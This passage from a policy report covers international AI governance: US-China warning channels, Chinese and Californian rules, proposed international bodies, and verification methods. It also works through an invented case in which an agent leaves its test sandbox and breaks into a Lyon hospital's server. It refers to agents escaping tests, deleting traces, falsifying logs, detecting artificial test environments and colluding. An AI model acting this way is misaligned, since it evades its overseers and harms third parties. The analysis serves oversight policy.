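The convention specifies several things that the AI announcements do not. When an accident has released radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release may cross a border and affect safety in another country, the state must notify the affected states "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The notice covers the time, place and nature of the accident. The state must then supply what it knows about the cause, the likely development and any protective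 measures, update this information, and answer reasonable questions. Each party names a contact point, and the IAEA's is available around the clock.

China and the United States are both parties to the convention, so they have already accepted such duties for another dangerous technology. The convention also shows that countries can agree to report an accident before they have proof of harm or a full explanation. But states kept their most sensitive activities out of the compulsory part, so reporting an accident with a nuclear weapon is voluntary. An agreement on AI might need a similar exception for military systems, although this would leave out some of the incidents most likely to cause a war.

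Countries can also detect a neighbour's radiation themselves. In autumn 2017, stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. No government admitted releasing it, but scientists traced it to the southern Urals and suspected a Russian reprocessing plant, which Russia denied was the source. Other countries thus learned that something had happened without an honest notice under the convention. An AI agent that copies files and deletes its traces leaves much less evidence.

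The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. It let leaders communicate but did not oblige them to report anything. A separate agreement in 1971 required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. It also covered unidentified objects detected by missile-warning systems, so each side could ask about a possible false alarm before acting on it. The 1971 agreement is probably the closest precedent for an AI channel between rivals, because it deals with accidents that the other side might mistake for attacks.

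A hotline also requires both sides to be willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China declined a call from the American defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart, even though the two militaries already had a telephone link. Operators in Washington and Moscow exchanged test messages every hour. Regular tests by junior staff would not have forced a minister to take the call, but they would make routine contact less of a political concession.

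### What Chinese law requires of developers

China regulates AI through a series of measures instead of one general act. The most important for chatbots are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of the algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials interpret this category broadly. In practice, they also test a chatbot before they accept its registration, so the procedure works much like a licence. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed it.

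The tests have numerical pass marks, which the EU and California have avoided. Under technical requirements from 2024, a provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and privacy violations. In sampled tests, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

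Numerical limits are easy to check, but a 95% refusal rate, which may be tolerable for offensive jokes, is too low for the most dangerous requests, such as instructions to make a nerve agent. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer.

Severe risks appear more prominently in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later. The second version covers loss of human control and the misuse of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Its subjects are similar to those of Western companies' safety frameworks, but Chinese experts wrote it as a single document for the whole industry, and companies do not have to follow it.

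China requires faster incident reporting than California, but for different events. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Since November 2025, most network operators have also had four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. These deadlines apply to the operator of the affected network, so the power company in Guangdong would have to report the break-in. It is less clear that a Chinese developer would have to report that its agent had broken into someone else's network.

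| Duty | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| Before public release | Security assessment and filing for services that can influence public opinion | Transparency report, without official approval |
| Severe risks | Voluntary national framework | Large developers publish their own framework and must follow it |
| Models not offered to the public | Outside the 2023 measures | Large developers report catastrophic risks from internal use |
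| Reports to the state | Illegal content; serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within one or four hours | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Warning to a foreign government | None in these rules | None |

Both systems require developers to disclose information about a model around the time of release and to report some incidents. Neither clearly requires a report when an agent leaves a test environment and enters a foreign computer without causing serious harm. China and the United States could each add that duty to their own law without agreeing on censorship, which takes up much of China's existing assessment, or on how much catastrophic risk is acceptable.

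### Chips and supply chains

While Bessent prepared for talks on shared warnings, other American officials were organising allies to protect AI technology from theft and economic pressure. On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The United States signed it with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

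The signatories promise to coordinate against economic coercion, supply disruptions, and the theft or smuggling of AI technologies that could pose significant risks to national security. The declaration covers the materials, software and knowledge behind such technologies, and the ports, power supplies and networks that the AI industry needs. It is therefore mainly about who controls the technology, although protecting against theft would also make it harder for criminals to obtain a dangerous model.

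All ten countries take part in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains that began in December 2025. The State Department said at its launch that the initiative was meant to reduce dependence that suppliers could use as leverage, not to isolate any country. Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing ideological divisions and "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. China is also promoting its own world AI organisation. Trump later sought support for Pax Silica in southeast Asia, where protesters met him in Manila, according to The Irish Times' *Trump arrives to protests in the Philippines* (2026).

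On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, NDTV reported. China could respond by limiting exports of minerals such as gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need.

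These controls could weaken an incident channel. If a Chinese developer's agent escaped from a rented server in Malaysia, a full notice might reveal that the developer had used chips the United States wanted to keep from it. The developer would then have a reason to hide where the agent had run, which investigators would need to know. Washington could promise not to use incident notices to enforce export controls. Aviation authorities often offer similar protection to pilots who report their own mistakes, because they learn more from the reports than they would gain from penalties. But a promise to overlook smuggling would be hard to defend in Congress.

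### Can rivals cooperate on warnings alone?

The optimistic view is that a warning channel requires very little of either country, since neither has to slow its research, share a model or trust the other's intentions. This makes the problem easier than the prisoner's dilemma over lax rules described earlier, in which each state had to give up an advantage. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on hotlines and accident notices while they had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at each other.

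Admitting a mistake still embarrasses a government. Suppose the embarrassment does 5 units of harm, while staying silent carries a 1% chance that the other side will trace the intrusion, mistake it for an attack and retaliate, doing 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm from silence is then 10 units, so a warning is worthwhile. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected harm falls to 1 unit and silence looks better. A channel based purely on self-interest will therefore work best for incidents that the victim would probably have discovered anyway. To get warnings about hidden incidents, governments need either a reporting duty on developers or a strong expectation that the other side will give warnings in return.

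Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press after the September summit that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable. Durability matters because Trump and Xi's relationship is unusually personal and Trump has two years left in office. An arrangement between duty officers could survive a change of president more easily than one that depends on the two leaders' friendship.

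The sceptical view is that talks about safety let both governments look responsible while they compete. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reported that Trump told the Shenzhen summit that AI needed care, but also that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He could use a vague agreement with Xi to answer domestic worries without imposing anything on American companies. Xi's motive is to keep Trump well disposed, which friendly talks on AI help him do. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, considers Trump Xi's best option because China needs to stop a "spiral" of export controls, according to a syndicated report on NDTV.

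The timing supports the sceptics. Three summits since May have produced talk of guardrails and an agreement to set up a channel, but the Commerce Department issued rules on chips three days before the third summit. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, does not expect any summit to change America's basic decision to compete with China.

But the channel can still be useful despite a mixed motive. The Soviet Union and the United States also used arms talks for publicity, and the hotline still carried messages during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967. The stronger objection is that the AI channel wasn't yet working two months after the leaders agreed to it, although a minimal version needs little more than two contact points and a short form. The 1986 convention took legal force about three months after formal negotiations began, with many more governments involved.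 Much of the difference may be due to Chernobyl, which shocked those governments more than any AI incident has so far.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. William Yang of the International Crisis Group, quoted in the syndicated report on NDTV, sees strong signs that Democrats in the new Congress will push for stricter chip controls. Before then, the two governments could name the offices responsible for AI warnings and exchange a test message without having to agree about chips.

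## Proposals for an international body

The channel between the United States and China would carry warnings only between those two governments. A larger group of countries, most with no frontier developer of their own, wants an institution that could set common standards and check compliance. By early December 2026, its supporters had not agreed on what kind of institution it should be.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

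Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the Call at the United Nations in New York on 21 September 2026. The signatories make three demands, each addressed to a different group, in the text that the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by people with enough access to assess the risks.
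2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing bodies and "explore creating" an institution that can set standards, "enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first demand is not addressed to legislatures, which is odd because only they can make a test mandatory. The third is cautious, since a government can explore an idea for years without acting on it. As Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, the Call creates no agency, sets no thresholds and makes no test compulsory.

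A capability threshold is harder to apply than a compute threshold because someone has to test the model. Suppose states agreed to meet once a model could complete AISI's 32-step network attack in half its attempts. They would first have to specify the tools, the computing power and the number of attempts, all of which can change the result. By the time they met, the model would already exist, and its developer might have been using it internally for weeks. A lower trigger of one attempt in five would give more warning, but GPT-5.5 reached that level in the spring of 2026.

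*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), an announcement by the President of the Republic of Finland, reported 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, as well as Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. A day later, the Dutch government's version had 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

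Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026) reported that leaders from 31 countries attended an online follow-up meeting on 28 October. Attending did not commit them to the text. Experts from interested countries are to discuss possible international mechanisms next, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*.

### What already exists

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without telling governments what to do. It resembles the UN's climate panel but is much smaller. The General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. On the day of the Call, the panel released a brief on AI safety and loss of human control, and UN secretary-general António Guterres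 encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to work with it, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a yearly meeting for governments and others to exchange views. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Neither body can demand a document from a developer or enter a data centre.

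China has proposed a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in Shanghai in July 2025 and offered the city as the headquarters. China presents the organisation mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and to bring national rules closer together, and its description does not include inspections of Chinese laboratories.

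At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked UN members to agree by 2027 on a framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it.

EU leaders had discussed AI in Dublin ten days earlier. António Costa, president of the European Council, argued that the EU's experience with its AI Act equips it to help shape international standards through the G7, the G20 and the UN, as InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026) reported. But much of the meeting was about funding European models. The leaders will return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

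British prime minister Andy Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to broker a global agreement, and has offered the expertise of AISI. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block an agreement.

### Four designs

Proposals for an international body draw on four older kinds of agreement, which differ in how much power governments give up.

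| | Board of regulators | Certification of countries | Inspection agency | Treaty limiting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent | Financial Stability Board | Civil aviation audits | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Arms control treaties |
| Members | Countries with large AI industries or markets | Potentially every country | States that accept inspectors | Must include the United States and China |
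| Powers | Recommends rules and reviews members | Audits each country's regulator | Checks declarations on site | Caps or slows training |
| Funding | A host institution or members | Members' contributions | Members' contributions | Members, plus the cost of monitoring |
| Enforcement | Peer pressure | Limits on trade with uncertified countries | Report to a political body | Sanctions or withdrawal by the other parties |
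| Likely speed | Months | Years | Years | Years, and ratification may fail |

Canada favours the first. Prime Minister Mark Carney, who chaired the Financial Stability Board from 2011 to 2018, called for a global "technology stability" body in September, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). His AI minister, Evan Solomon, then discussed a Technology Stability Board with G7 counterparts. On 3 December, Solomon said that Canada wanted something set up "very quickly" but did not directly answer when reporters asked whether the board was confirmed, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

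The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators, including those of the United States and China. Its charter creates no legal duties, but the board has changed how large banks operate. Since 2011 it has published a list of banks whose failure could damage the world economy, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital. An AI board could similarly keep a common list of frontier models, so that each regulator would not have to argue separately with a developer about whether a model counts as one.

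Solomon said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. That would give it a larger role than its namesake, the Financial Stability Board, which leaves the examination of banks to national supervisors. If Canada wants the board to test models itself, the board will need laboratories, secure access and a lot of money. If national institutes run the tests and the board compares the results, its work would overlap with that of the network AISI coordinates.

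The analogy is also imperfect because central bankers already have legal powers over banks, so they can usually apply at home a recommendation they agree to in Basel. CAISI, the American testing office, has no comparable power over AI developers. The Commission's AI Office does, so the European member of the board could act on a recommendation that the American member could only pass on.

Støre compared his proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material and look for losses on the scale of 8 kilograms of plutonium, which they treat as roughly enough for a state to make a bomb. A frontier model's weights fit on a few storage drives and can be copied without removing the original. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to watch chips and data centres, which are large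 and scarce, more than the models themselves.

In an open letter on 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body with a narrower job. It would set containment standards for models with strong hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which the scientists eventually want made public. They also want developers to keep frontier models "air-gapped" at first, meaning cut off from outside networks (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026).

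An effective air gap would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It would be harder to use for a task like the one that led to the Medicare breach, where the agent needed the web for research. The developer would have to build an offline copy of many websites, and a model may detect that the copy is artificial. These drawbacks would be acceptable in early tests of a dangerous model, but developers would still need to test how it behaves online before releasing it. The registry is easier to start because it requires no new technology, and participating governments could collect reports while they debate standards.

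The most demanding design is a treaty that limits AI development itself. In July 2026 employees of several competing companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026). A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so most of the tools would have to show whether its rivals had slowed too.

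Other groups have drafted limits on AI or called on governments to set them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and require monitoring of clusters of more than 16 advanced chips. The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, but left the choice of limits to negotiators.

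Any fixed cap on computing power becomes less effective over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP could match, after two years, the performance that had required 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Negotiators would have to lower the cap regularly, and each reduction would restrict more companies and universities.

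### How a country would be certified

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes certifying countries. The proposal is based partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency that audits how well governments supervise their airlines but does not inspect every airline itself. An international AI organisation would audit governments in the same way, which would leave each country to regulate its own companies and keep foreign inspectors away from most trade secrets.

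A hypothetical country has two frontier developers and a large data centre that rents chips to foreign companies. In this example, the organisation's members have agreed that a certified country must know about every training run above 10^26 FLOP, be able to stop a dangerous release, and warn foreign victims within 72 hours of learning about a breach.

The government first sends its laws, budgets and staff lists. Auditors then spend two weeks in the country. They choose one recent model and follow its file from the first notice to its release, asking who tested it and what the regulator did about a bad result. They do the same with one incident. The auditors might find that the laws are excellent but the regulator has only three employees, who have never rejected a safety report. They would then propose corrections, such as hiring evaluators, and return after six months.

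If the country still fails, members restrict trade with it. Trager and colleagues suggest banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and banning exports to those countries of the specialised chips that AI developers need. The export ban is more practical because customs officers can seize chips but cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to help design a washing machine. Members could also forbid their own companies to buy access to AI services from uncertified countries.

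In the earlier example of two states, lax rules gave a state a benefit of 3 and harm at home of 2, a net gain of 1. Suppose the state would lose 4 if all its foreign trade in AI and chips ended. If members of the scheme account for a share *s* of that trade, a ban causes a loss of 4*s*, and strict rules become more attractive once *s* exceeds one quarter. The scheme can therefore work without every country, provided its members include enough customers or chip suppliers.

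Aviation shows that international pressure on national regulators can work, though slowly. ICAO auditors found serious weaknesses in Thailand's supervision of its airlines in 2015. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's rating later that year. ICAO removed its public warning in 2017 after Thailand reformed its regulator, but the United States did not restore the country's rating until 2025.

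Trade law would probably allow a carefully designed ban. The United States once barred shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles as American law required. A World Trade Organization appeals body ruled against the United States in 1998 for applying the rule too rigidly and treating some countries worse than others. In 2001, after the United States made its certification more flexible, the same body accepted the scheme. An AI ban would likewise have to exempt countries whose laws differ but achieve a comparable result.

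French president Emmanuel Macron proposed a simpler link between safety and trade in a video message to the Barbados summit. He argued that market access should depend on accepting the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, the joint text announced on 9 November, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. This would be quicker than auditing dozens of regulators, but a signature is much weaker evidence than an audit.

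### What inspectors could check

In their 2025 report *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues identified six largely independent approaches to verification for large-scale AI, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. If one approach failed, another might detect a violation. They also concluded that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

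Chips are the easiest starting point because few factories can make the most advanced ones. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of them for American designers, and an inspectorate could register each chip by serial number as it left the factory. China also makes its own AI chips, so its factories would have to take part. Chips that have already left the factory are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips into China in 2024.

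Inspectors can also use a chip's response time to help verify its location. Their server sends the chip a request that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip shows that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. The method cannot prove that a chip is far away, because its owner can delay the reply. Nvidia had built optional location software on this principle by December 2025. The method is close to practical use, although owners might tamper with the software.

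Satellites can already find large data centres from their size, cooling equipment and power lines. Using 40% of their capacity, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, while 2,000 would take about four years. A secret frontier training run would therefore need either a very large site or many smaller ones working together. But satellites cannot show what the chips are doing, and a cloud company may have ordinary reasons for owning 100,000 of them.

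Inspectors could check a declared training run if the developer saved copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. They would choose some intervals at random, repeat that part of the training and compare the resulting weights with the saved ones. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 60 would give a 95% chance of catching at least one false interval (1 − 0.95^60). The method is difficult to engineer because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware. Researchers have published such methods since at least 2023, but no government uses them to verify an agreement. They also cannot detect a run that the developer never declared.

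Inspectors could place devices on the cables between chips to help determine whether the chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. Chips exchange enormous amounts of data during training and usually less when answering questions. The difference has become less clear because developers now train models partly by having them generate and grade large numbers of answers, which looks much like ordinary use.

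Inspectors could check that customers get the same model that passed an evaluation by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights, a technique computer scientists have used for decades, if they can take a fingerprint on both occasions. To keep the weights secret from the tester and the test questions secret from the developer, a government could run the test in a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. This technology is on sale but not yet safe against a determined state. In October 2025, academic researchers extracted secrets from several such systems by attaching equipment costing less than $1,000 to the computer's memory, and the owner of a data centre would have plenty of time to do the same.

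### If the United States stays out

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). A treaty that limits AI development would almost certainly fail without the United States. Even a president who supported one would need two thirds of the Senate to approve it, and the Democrats will have fewer seats than that in the new Congress.

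The looser designs could still go ahead if the United States declined to join at first. A board of regulators needs no treaty, so American officials could join under a later president without Senate approval. Other governments could meanwhile compare evaluations and pool incident reports, including those that American companies must file in Europe, though they would see little of what happens inside American laboratories. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, has stressed that states may monitor models in different ways, as Libnanews noted. That flexibility would also make it easier for a reluctant government to join later.

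Governments can build a verification system before a ban takes effect. The treaty banning all nuclear tests, which opened for signature in 1996, has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. But its organisation runs a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. An AI body could similarly develop chip registers and test inspection methods in countries that volunteered. However, most AI verification requires the data centre's owner to grant access, while the nuclear stations can detect an explosion in a country that refuses to cooperate.

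Certification would be hardest to use against the United States. If the country were uncertified and members banned its AI services, their own companies would lose access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The ban could hurt the members more than the United States, though the same threat would work on a small country with one developer.

### Who would control the institution

At the Barbados summit, Guterres warned that power was passing from states to a small number of companies and people, and called this the largest transfer of power in human history. An international body could return some of that power to governments, but it could also become dangerous itself. If one office could locate and switch off every advanced chip, whoever controlled that office could disable another country's hospitals along with its AI laboratories. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification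 needs protection against abuse and the concentration of power.

The danger depends on the body's design. A body that can count chips but not disable them has much less control than one that can do both, and governments can assign standards, inspections and penalties to separate bodies. The IAEA already works partly in this way, since its inspectors cannot impose sanctions. The drawback of this separation is that the states that decide on penalties can protect an ally.

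Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, worries that the largest companies will write the rules. He told a conference in September that a few companies in Silicon Valley should not be "trying to pull up the ladder behind them", according to CityNews. He was objecting to Amodei's request that the US government relax antitrust law so that companies can work together on safety. Gomez competes with Anthropic, and researchers gave Cohere's safety framework the lowest score of the twelve they graded, but he has a fair point about cost. If the new rules cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of its revenue on them, while one with $100 million would spend 20%.

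Thresholds based on revenue or computing power would exempt most small companies. Choosing experts is harder, because people who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Governments could pay the staff well, restrict which jobs they take next and publish the reasons for each standard. The scientists' letter also counts against the suspicion that only incumbents want an international body, since it proposes much stricter rules than the companies accepted in the White House accord.

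### Whether it would come too late

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, warned that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate and that companies could carry on as before in the meantime, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather the EU and the United States enforce their existing laws, including those against hacking, and threaten executives with prison.

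The precedents support his view of the timetable. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute took effect in July 1957. The Red Lines campaign's deadline of December 2026 is about to pass without an agreement. The G20 moved much faster when it created the Financial Stability Board in April 2009, less than seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, but it was enlarging a forum that had existed for ten years.

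Existing law leaves more gaps than Spielkamp suggests. The main American hacking statute punishes people who enter a computer intentionally or knowingly, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that an executive intended what an agent did in a test. Enforcing the EU's AI Act would not give Kenya or Australia a right to a warning. Governments can enforce existing law while they negotiate a new institution, as long as ministers do not use the talks as a reason to postpone enforcement.

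### Poorer countries

A small body could act quickly but would leave out most of the people its decisions affect. The Financial Stability Board has members from 24 countries and territories, plus the EU's institutions, and South Africa is the only African member. A technology board with a similar design would probably consist of the countries that sell AI and a few large customers.

Under certification, a country with no developers and no AI regulator might fail its audit and lose access to chips that its universities need. The organisation could require much less of such a country, for example that it track large data centres on its territory and name an office to receive warnings. Audits need not be expensive. If each cost $1 million and the organisation visited all 193 UN members every five years, it would spend about $39 million a year, less than a tenth of the IAEA's regular budget.

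In return for inspections, the IAEA also helps states use nuclear technology in medicine and farming, which gives countries without weapons or power stations a reason to join. The Call's second demand, access to expertise and trusted evaluation in every region, could serve the same purpose. At the Barbados summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI needed to spread faster in the global South. A health ministry in Nairobi that buys an American model may need an independent test of the model's medical advice in Swahili long before it needs data centre inspectors.

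## How the new duties differ from product regulation

The existing duties that an international body would coordinate come from different legal traditions. The EU put its rules for frontier models inside a product law, while California wrote a disclosure law for companies. How far these rules depart from ordinary product law affects who pays for harm and whether anyone learns about an escaped AI agent before it injures somebody.

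### Compared with the rules for a lathe

| | Industrial lathe in the EU | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| What the law covers | Mainly the machine | Mainly the developer's management of risk |
| When duties begin | Before the first sale | In California, when training starts; in the EU, before release, though lawyers dispute how long before |
| Yardstick | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Capabilities, with training compute as a stand-in |
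| Who sets the acceptable risk | Legislators and standards bodies | Largely the developer |
| What the maker must report | A dangerous product, even before an accident | Mostly harm that has already happened |
| Correction after release | Withdrawal or recall | The developer can switch off a model it hosts, but nobody can recall public weights |

An inspector can judge a lathe without meeting the people who built it, but some of the new AI duties concern how a developer runs itself. California's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that broke its own safety framework, even if its models have harmed nobody. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also covers how the company is organized. A large signatory can meet one of its commitments partly by making an executive who does not also run research or products responsible for monitoring risk. Another suggested sign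 of compliance is an anonymous survey in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. In some EU conformity procedures for products, a notified body also approves the manufacturer's quality system, but that system matters only because it affects the machines.

If a prototype lathe injures a machinist inside the factory, the injury falls mainly under workplace law rather than product law. That division suits a machine that does little before it is sold, but AI models can be in use well before release. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. Developers now use unreleased models to help design the next ones. A developer may also keep a model permanently for its own use, and a duty that starts at sale would never apply to that model.

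The assessment criteria have changed too. A lathe manufacturer considers how buyers will use the machine. Under the Code, a developer also considers a model's propensities, meaning the ways it tends to behave. The listed examples include collusion with other AI systems and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that would bind a person in the same position. The developer then decides how much of this behavior is tolerable, whereas a lathe manufacturer can mostly rely on a published standard.

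Ordinary product law has stricter reporting requirements than the new AI duties. An EU manufacturer that has reason to believe its product is dangerous must tell the authorities immediately, even if no accident has occurred. American makers of consumer goods have 24 hours to report a defect that could create a substantial hazard. By contrast, three of the four categories of reportable incident in California's frontier AI law require actual harm.

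Recalling a model is easy while it runs only on the developer's own servers, but hard once its weights are public. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded a model and 99.9% of them delete it on request. A recall of 10,000 dangerous lathes with the same response would be very successful, since only ten would remain. But people can turn ten remaining copies of a model back into 10,000 in an afternoon. A regulator that wants to prevent harm from open weights therefore has to act before publication, when the evidence about a model's risks is weakest.

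### One incident under four sets of rules

In this invented case, a large Californian developer discovers from its logs at 9 a.m. on Monday 1 February 2027 that, a week earlier, an agent in an internal test left its sandbox, entered a hospital's server in Lyon and copied files. The hospital kept running and nobody was injured. The developer trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, partly in New York, and has not released it. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice and the Paris Declaration.

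| Rules | Is a report due? | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 6 February |
| EU AI Act without the Code | Uncertain | AI Office | "Without undue delay" |
| California | No, unless the model deceived its developer | Office of Emergency Services | 16 February, if due |
| New York | No, with the same exception | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 9 a.m. on 4 February, if due |
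| Paris Declaration | No | No recipient named | No deadline |

The first difficulty in applying the AI Act is that nobody has put the model on the market. Pistillo regards the Act's application to internal models as an open question and examines several ways it might cover them. One is that the Act covers foreign providers if the output of their AI system is used in the Union. The agent's commands were arguably such an output once the hospital's server carried them out. But that provision concerns AI systems, and the reporting duty in Article 55 applies to providers of models. The separate reporting duty for AI systems, in Article 73, covers only high-risk systems, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) makes clear. Breaking into a hospital's server does not make an agent being tested in California a high-risk system. A Commission official has said that the Act applies once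 a model escapes and affects the EU market, but no court has tested that view.

The Code gives the Commission a better argument, since signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". Whether this incident counts as serious depends on what the agent copied. If the files were patient records, the copying probably breached data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, so the incident would fit the Act's definition. If they were software settings, the Commission could rely only on the Code's category for cybersecurity breaches, and the company could dispute that it applies.

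Reporting would carry little risk for the company. The Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The first report only has to cover what the company knows about the dates, the victim, the chain of events, the model's part in them and the response. The analysis of causes can follow.

California's law applies to unreleased models, so it covers the developer, but the developer would have to report this incident only under the category for deceiving the developer, which might apply if the model had falsified a log. The law's 24-hour rule for imminent danger applies only when the danger comes from a "critical safety incident", and most kinds of critical safety incident require that somebody has already been hurt. The rule would probably not apply even if the agent had reached the controls of the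 hospital's infusion pumps and might return.

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, uses the same four categories. The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. New York does better than California on sharing reports afterward. Its office may pass them to "other governmental entities", a phrase that could include the French authorities, whereas California's list of recipients stops at the federal government.

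The Paris Declaration describes the event most accurately, since the text on Government.nl mentions "AI control incidents", but it obliges nobody to report one.

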